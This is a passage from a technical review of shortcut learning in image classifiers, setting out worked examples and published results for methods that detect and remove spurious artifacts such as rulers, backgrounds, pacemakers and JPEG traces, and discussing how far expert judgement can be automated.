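Each of Delzer and Bender's datasets had one designated artifact, and they call the effect of several interacting artifacts an open question. Real collections, such as the skin photographs, often have more than one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that once a developer has removed the known shortcuts, a model may start relying on unknown ones, which the usual tests would miss because they only check for known shortcuts.

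Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi shows with a simple model that a correction can do harm even if the network doesn't come to rely more on the remaining shortcuts. In this model, the network adds up independent clues. A clue that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images has the weight

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

and it counts for the correct answer when it agrees with the label and against it when it doesn't. The network is right if the total is above zero.

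A network might judge skin photographs by the lesion, a ruler and ink. The lesion agrees with the label in about 88% of the training images and has a weight of about 2. The ruler agrees in about 95% and has a weight of about 3, and the ink agrees in about 82% and has a weight of about 1.5. The table shows the totals for photographs in which the lesion points to the correct answer.

| Photographs | No correction | Ink corrected | Ruler corrected |
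|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler and ink both agree with the label | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the ruler misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Only the ink misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Correcting for ink makes the network wrong on photographs where only the ruler misleads, because the lesion outweighed the ruler only when combined with the ink. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −1. Correcting for the ruler alone makes the network right in all four groups, because the lesion outweighs the ink. In this model, the developer should therefore correct for the strongest shortcut first and can stop once the valid evidence outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

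Alavi tested these predictions on photographs of birds with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The corrections used edited images, not CAVs.

| Corrected for | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

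Each partial correction improved the worst group but made the network less accurate on the images where the other shortcut misled it. The losses can be much larger. When Alavi planted eight artifacts in the task with cats and dogs and corrected for four, accuracy on images in which only uncorrected artifacts were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average.

Just Train Twice, which doesn't target particular artifacts, trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, Alavi found that this method removed the difference in accuracy caused by the background but widened the difference caused by the second object to 16.4 points.

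Several artifacts also make it harder for DFR and Group DRO to find enough images, because these methods work with groups. Three artifacts and two classes make 16 groups. If two artifacts each contradict the label in 2% of a class of 500 images, independently of each other, the expected number of images in which both do is only 0.2. CAVs have an advantage here, since each vector needs only images with and without its own artifact. But every additional vector can also remove valid features, as happened when Bareeva and colleagues suppressed ten background objects at once. A developer therefore has to weigh the risk of leaving an artifact uncorrected against the risk of removing valid features. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of artifacts is the only direct way to see which does more damage.

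## How much of the expert's work can be automated?

The expert has had three jobs so far: proposing features that might be artifacts, labelling the images that contain them, and judging whether a feature is a legitimate reason for a prediction. Software already does part of the first two, since SpRAy produces clusters to inspect and ranking images by their bias score shortens the labelling. Several newer methods need even less help from the expert, and the papers introducing them often call them automatic or label-free. These methods tend to automate only some of the three jobs and still need an expert for the others, so it helps to check which ones each method takes over.

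### Learning from the classifier's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, propose artifact directions for a finished classifier. They need held-out images with ordinary class labels, but no artifact labels. Suppose a network relies on water to recognise waterbirds. It will tend to miss waterbirds on land, and adding "water" to their activations would correct the mistake. It will also take some landbirds on water for waterbirds, and removing "water" would correct that. The method looks for concepts with this pattern:

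1. For each class, collect the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches, and record the patches' activations at the last layer before the head. Activations at this layer are never negative.
2. Write the activations as the rows of a matrix *A* and approximate it as *UW*<sup>⊤</sup>, with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*. Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and *U* holds the amount of each concept in each patch. Because concepts can only add up and never cancel, they often correspond to something recognisable, such as leaves or waves.
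3. Take the images of the class that the network missed and the images that it wrongly assigned to the class. Move each activation *a* in the direction that reduces the classification loss *L*, and set any negative values to zero:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

4. Express *a* and *a*′ as mixtures of the concepts, and record which concepts the step has switched on or off.
5. Score each concept by the average of two net shares: the share of missed images in which the step switches it on, and the share of wrongly accepted images in which the step switches it off.

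In an example with two concepts, the bird's own features and water, the waterbird score is *a*<sub>1</sub> + 2*a*<sub>2</sub> − 3. The network predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. The step is 1.5 times the vector (1, 2).

| Image | Activation | Score | Activation after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (2, 0) | −1 | (3.5, 3) |
| Landbird on water | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 0) |

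The step switches water on in the first image and off in the second, so water scores 1. The bird's features were already on in the first image and off in the second, so they score 0.

Vitry and colleagues treat every concept with a score above 0.55 as an artifact. To suppress an artifact, they subtract its contribution from the activation of each new image and rescale the result to the activation's original length. This resembles P-ClArC, except that it sets the contribution to zero instead of the clean average. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour in 95% of the training images.

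| Dataset | Held-out images | No correction | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Same shortcut | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA, blond hair | Same shortcut | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST | Same shortcut | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| | Colours independent of digits | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| | Colours reassigned | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

The method works best on Waterbirds. A separate image-labelling model gave the main flagged concepts labels such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. But the researchers knew that the background was the artifact and used this to choose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold. Even with this knowledge, the method reached 63.8%, far below the 92.9% they quote for DFR, which had group labels and a larger network.

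CelebA is a fairer test because Vitry and colleagues reused the Waterbirds settings. Gender was the known shortcut, but the flagged concepts had an average correlation of only 0.16 with it, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. The flagged concepts showed lips, eyes, hairlines, dark backgrounds and hair. One for "blond" showed long blond hair, and one for "not blond" showed only dark hair, although hair colour is what this classifier should use. They suggest that the first concept may represent the hair's shape, but the patches contain both shape and colour, so looking at them doesn't settle the question. Accuracy in the worst group improved by ten points, but the result for random concepts is a weak baseline because it has an error of 17.9 points.

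On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts corresponded to the colours, but suppressing them reduced accuracy on the worst group. Colour and shape were probably entangled in the network's representation, so removing the colour also removed information about the digit's shape. The method also never flagged grey, the colour that accompanied the digit 9, apparently because the network treated grey as the default and didn't represent it strongly.

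The method also wrongly flagged one or two concepts on average in networks trained without any colour shortcut. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of held-out images and to 75.5% with another. A person who looked at the flagged concepts first might have prevented the drop.

### Starting from a list of names

Someone has to look at the patches to name a direction found this way. In the earlier *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) started with a list of 224 named concepts, such as "bed" and "stripes". They used an image generator to make 200 pictures of each concept and computed a classifier CAV from them. Their method, DISC, then tests which of these vectors have an unstable connection with a class.

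DISC first clusters the images in each class and combines the clusters into several groups, each containing all the classes. For each group, it calculates how that group alone would change the last layer's weights, and projects the change onto each concept's CAV. The result measures how strongly the group links the concept to a class. The concept's score is the variance of this number across groups. If the link between "bed" and "cat" is 0.9 in a group of indoor pictures and 0.1 in a group of outdoor ones, the variance is 0.16, while links of 0.5 and 0.6 for the cat's shape give a variance of only 0.0025. DISC then blends pictures of beds into pictures of dogs so that beds no longer indicate cats. It updates the scores after every epoch.

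On skin photographs with seven artifacts, the correction raised the network's AUC from 0.36 to 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance. The ordinary network did worse than chance because the training sets exaggerated the artifacts' correlation with melanoma. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.7%, but the researchers also gave extra weight to the smallest groups, which requires group labels.

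The highest-scoring concepts for the skin photographs were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". The list didn't include "ruler", but the vector for rulers resembled the one for stripes, so even an incomplete list can give a useful hint. A person still has to work out that "stripes" refers to rulers. "Dotted" is harder to interpret, because it could refer to bubbles in the gel that dermatologists put on the skin or to irregular dots, which are a sign of melanoma. People had also chosen the categories of concept for each dataset.

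### Removing a shortcut without identifying it

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, do without names. They compare held-out images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class. Whatever these images share and the network relies on can't be a defining feature of that class, or so the method assumes. It learns a few directions, the columns of a matrix *B*, and projects each activation *a* onto the space they span:

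$$s = B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top a$$

Training adjusts *B* until the head makes the same prediction from *s* alone, while keeping *s* close to *a*. The researchers then retrain the last layer to minimise the ratio of the loss on the full activations to the loss on the projections. The new head should classify whole images correctly and fail when it receives only the shared part.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The chest X-ray task was to tell images with a medical finding from those without one, and the groups also depended on the patient's race and gender. DFR normally needs group labels, but here it balanced only the classes.

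| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR with class labels | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.6 | 72.2 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |

ShortcutProbe has a clear advantage on CelebA. On the other two datasets, retraining the last layer on held-out images gives nearly the same result without searching for shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues also found that random directions helped somewhat, so better accuracy doesn't prove that the learned directions represent artifacts. On CheXpert, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%.

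A developer who uses this method never learns what the network has stopped using, so an expert can't object if the correction is wrong. The underlying assumption can also be wrong, because a network may confuse two diseases that share a genuine sign, without using any artifact.

### Sparse features and concept circuits

A sparse autoencoder provides a large collection of directions without example images. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

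$$a \approx b + \sum_j f_j(a)\, n_j$$

Here *n<sub>j</sub>* is a direction, *f<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) is the amount of that direction in the activation *a*, and most of these amounts are zero. With luck, one of the directions represents rulers.

Someone then has to find the shortcut's direction among thousands. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 directions on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. To find the directions for land and water, they compared how strongly each direction was present, on average, in images with and without that background. This requires the same labels as a Pattern-CAV. Setting the selected directions to zero raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 22.4% to only 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they accepted some loss in the other groups.

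In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) propose candidate shortcuts without using labels. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which learns sparse features that reproduce part of the computation in a vision transformer's layers. Its weights measure how strongly a feature in one layer feeds into a feature in a later one. For each class, they compare this strength with how often the two features are active together in images of the class. If the connection is strong but the features are rarely active together, they classify the earlier feature as a shortcut. The method identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds. They show results for only these two classes, and earlier researchers had already found both shortcuts.

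The rule also treats a feature as a genuine cause if it has a strong connection and occurs often. An artifact that appears in most images of a class would therefore pass, and a valid sign that few patients have would fail. Chen and colleagues combined images from three collections to make the frequencies more representative, but this may be difficult for a rare disease.

Their removal experiment is less automatic than their search, because someone first had to divide the training images by background. They recorded which features a classifier built on CLIP used for training images with water backgrounds and which it used for those with land backgrounds, then suppressed every feature that appeared in only one of the two lists. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder reached 53%. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to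 95%.

### Can a language model do the naming and judging?

Language models can describe directions that a person would otherwise have to interpret by looking at images. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used one to describe the features of medical image networks. *SPELUNKA* (2026) starts from captions instead. One model captions every image, and another extracts objects, properties and settings from the captions. Each of these becomes a candidate cue, and the captions also provide labels for which images contain it. The method then tests which cues a vision-language model associates with a given query. This automates both proposing cues and labelling images, but only for cues that appear in captions, which might mention a ruler but probably not a slight increase in brightness.

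Other methods compare what a network uses with what it ought to use. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes an audit of a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule, which tells doctors to consider a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025) combined each component's contribution to a prediction with a measure of how well its meaning fits the class. They found hundreds of surprising components in CLIP networks, but some were linked to words with several meanings, so a poor fit isn't proof of an artifact. The ABCDE rule also leaves hard cases open, such as whether a bluish tint comes from the lesion or the camera.

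Even when a model does the audit, people may supply much of the judgement in advance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) prompts a model to audit sparse-autoencoder features of chest X-rays for a classifier that should detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung. The model is told that every positive case in the training data also has a chest drain, so the classifier could detect the treatment instead of the condition. The prompt also lists medical devices, image borders and text, so the model only has to recognise these things in the highlighted patches.

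That can still save a lot of work when there are thousands of features. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) similarly divides the work between people, who state what matters for each class, and a vision-language model, which turns this into corrections for individual images. To save computation, the method corrects only the images on which the classifier is most confident, assuming that shortcuts produce confident predictions.

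Combining many statistical tests doesn't remove the need for human input either. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods, but the user has to name the attributes to test. Three of the methods in its benchmark raised a false alarm on every synthetic dataset without a shortcut. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree eliminated these false alarms. The benchmark excluded CAVs, partly because a user has to provide the examples.

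### Why a statistical pattern can't settle the pacemaker question

Suppose a classifier uses pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. It will miss some enlarged hearts in patients without a pacemaker and wrongly diagnose some patients who have one. The gradient step would add "pacemaker" to the missed cases and remove it from the false alarms, so the pacemaker concept would get a high score. Whether a pacemaker is a valid clue depends on the classifier's purpose, but the score would be the same either way, because neither the activations nor the class labels contain information about that purpose.

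A real sign of disease can produce the same pattern as a shortcut if only some patients have it. A classifier that relies on the blue-white veil may miss melanomas without one and misclassify harmless growths that look similar. Vitry and colleagues' method could then flag the veil, and suppressing it would probably make the classifier miss more melanomas. Wu and colleagues' variance score has the same weakness if the veil is common in one cluster of melanomas and rare in another. Both methods detect unreliable evidence, so they can flag valid medical signs, which are often unreliable.

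### Artifacts that no expert can see

An expert cannot see some artifacts even when looking at the right images. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can unintentionally correlate with an image's subject. In a collection of about 40 million web images with camera data, for example, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

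To test whether such correlations create shortcuts, the researchers defined 22 JPEG compression settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then trained networks on versions of the collection in which a growing share of images were compressed with their class's setting. The stronger the correlation, the more accurately a linear classifier could identify the JPEG setting from the network's activations. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed like the training images, so an ordinary held-out set would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

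The networks also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. Apparently the networks had learned to respond to fine pixel patterns in general. In an ordinary ResNet50, JPEG settings were easy to identify after the early blocks and harder in later ones. In networks trained with a strong correlation, these settings became easier to identify in later blocks too. Finding a trace in an early layer is therefore not enough to show that the network depends on it.

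The usual explanations wouldn't help an expert much here, because the patches that most strongly activate a "camera" direction would look like ordinary photographs. The expert might name the direction after whatever the patches happened to show. Medical images can contain similar signals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can use subtle cues that people don't notice, including ones related to sex, age or race.

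Software can sometimes label these artifacts more easily than a person can. Image files may list the camera, and hospital records may list the scanner, so a developer could use these records to sort images for a CAV. Stojnić and colleagues created their own labels by recompressing images with known settings. They then added a linear layer to existing networks and trained it to make the settings hard to identify. This also made the networks less sensitive to other traces, including the camera's, and preserved or slightly improved their ability to recognise objects. Automatic labelling helps only if someone suspects the processing or the equipment and has a record of it or can reproduce its effect.

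Even these traces are artifacts only for some tasks. The networks trained with strong JPEG correlations distinguished AI-generated images from real photographs better than the ordinary one did, and fine pixel patterns are legitimate evidence for that task.
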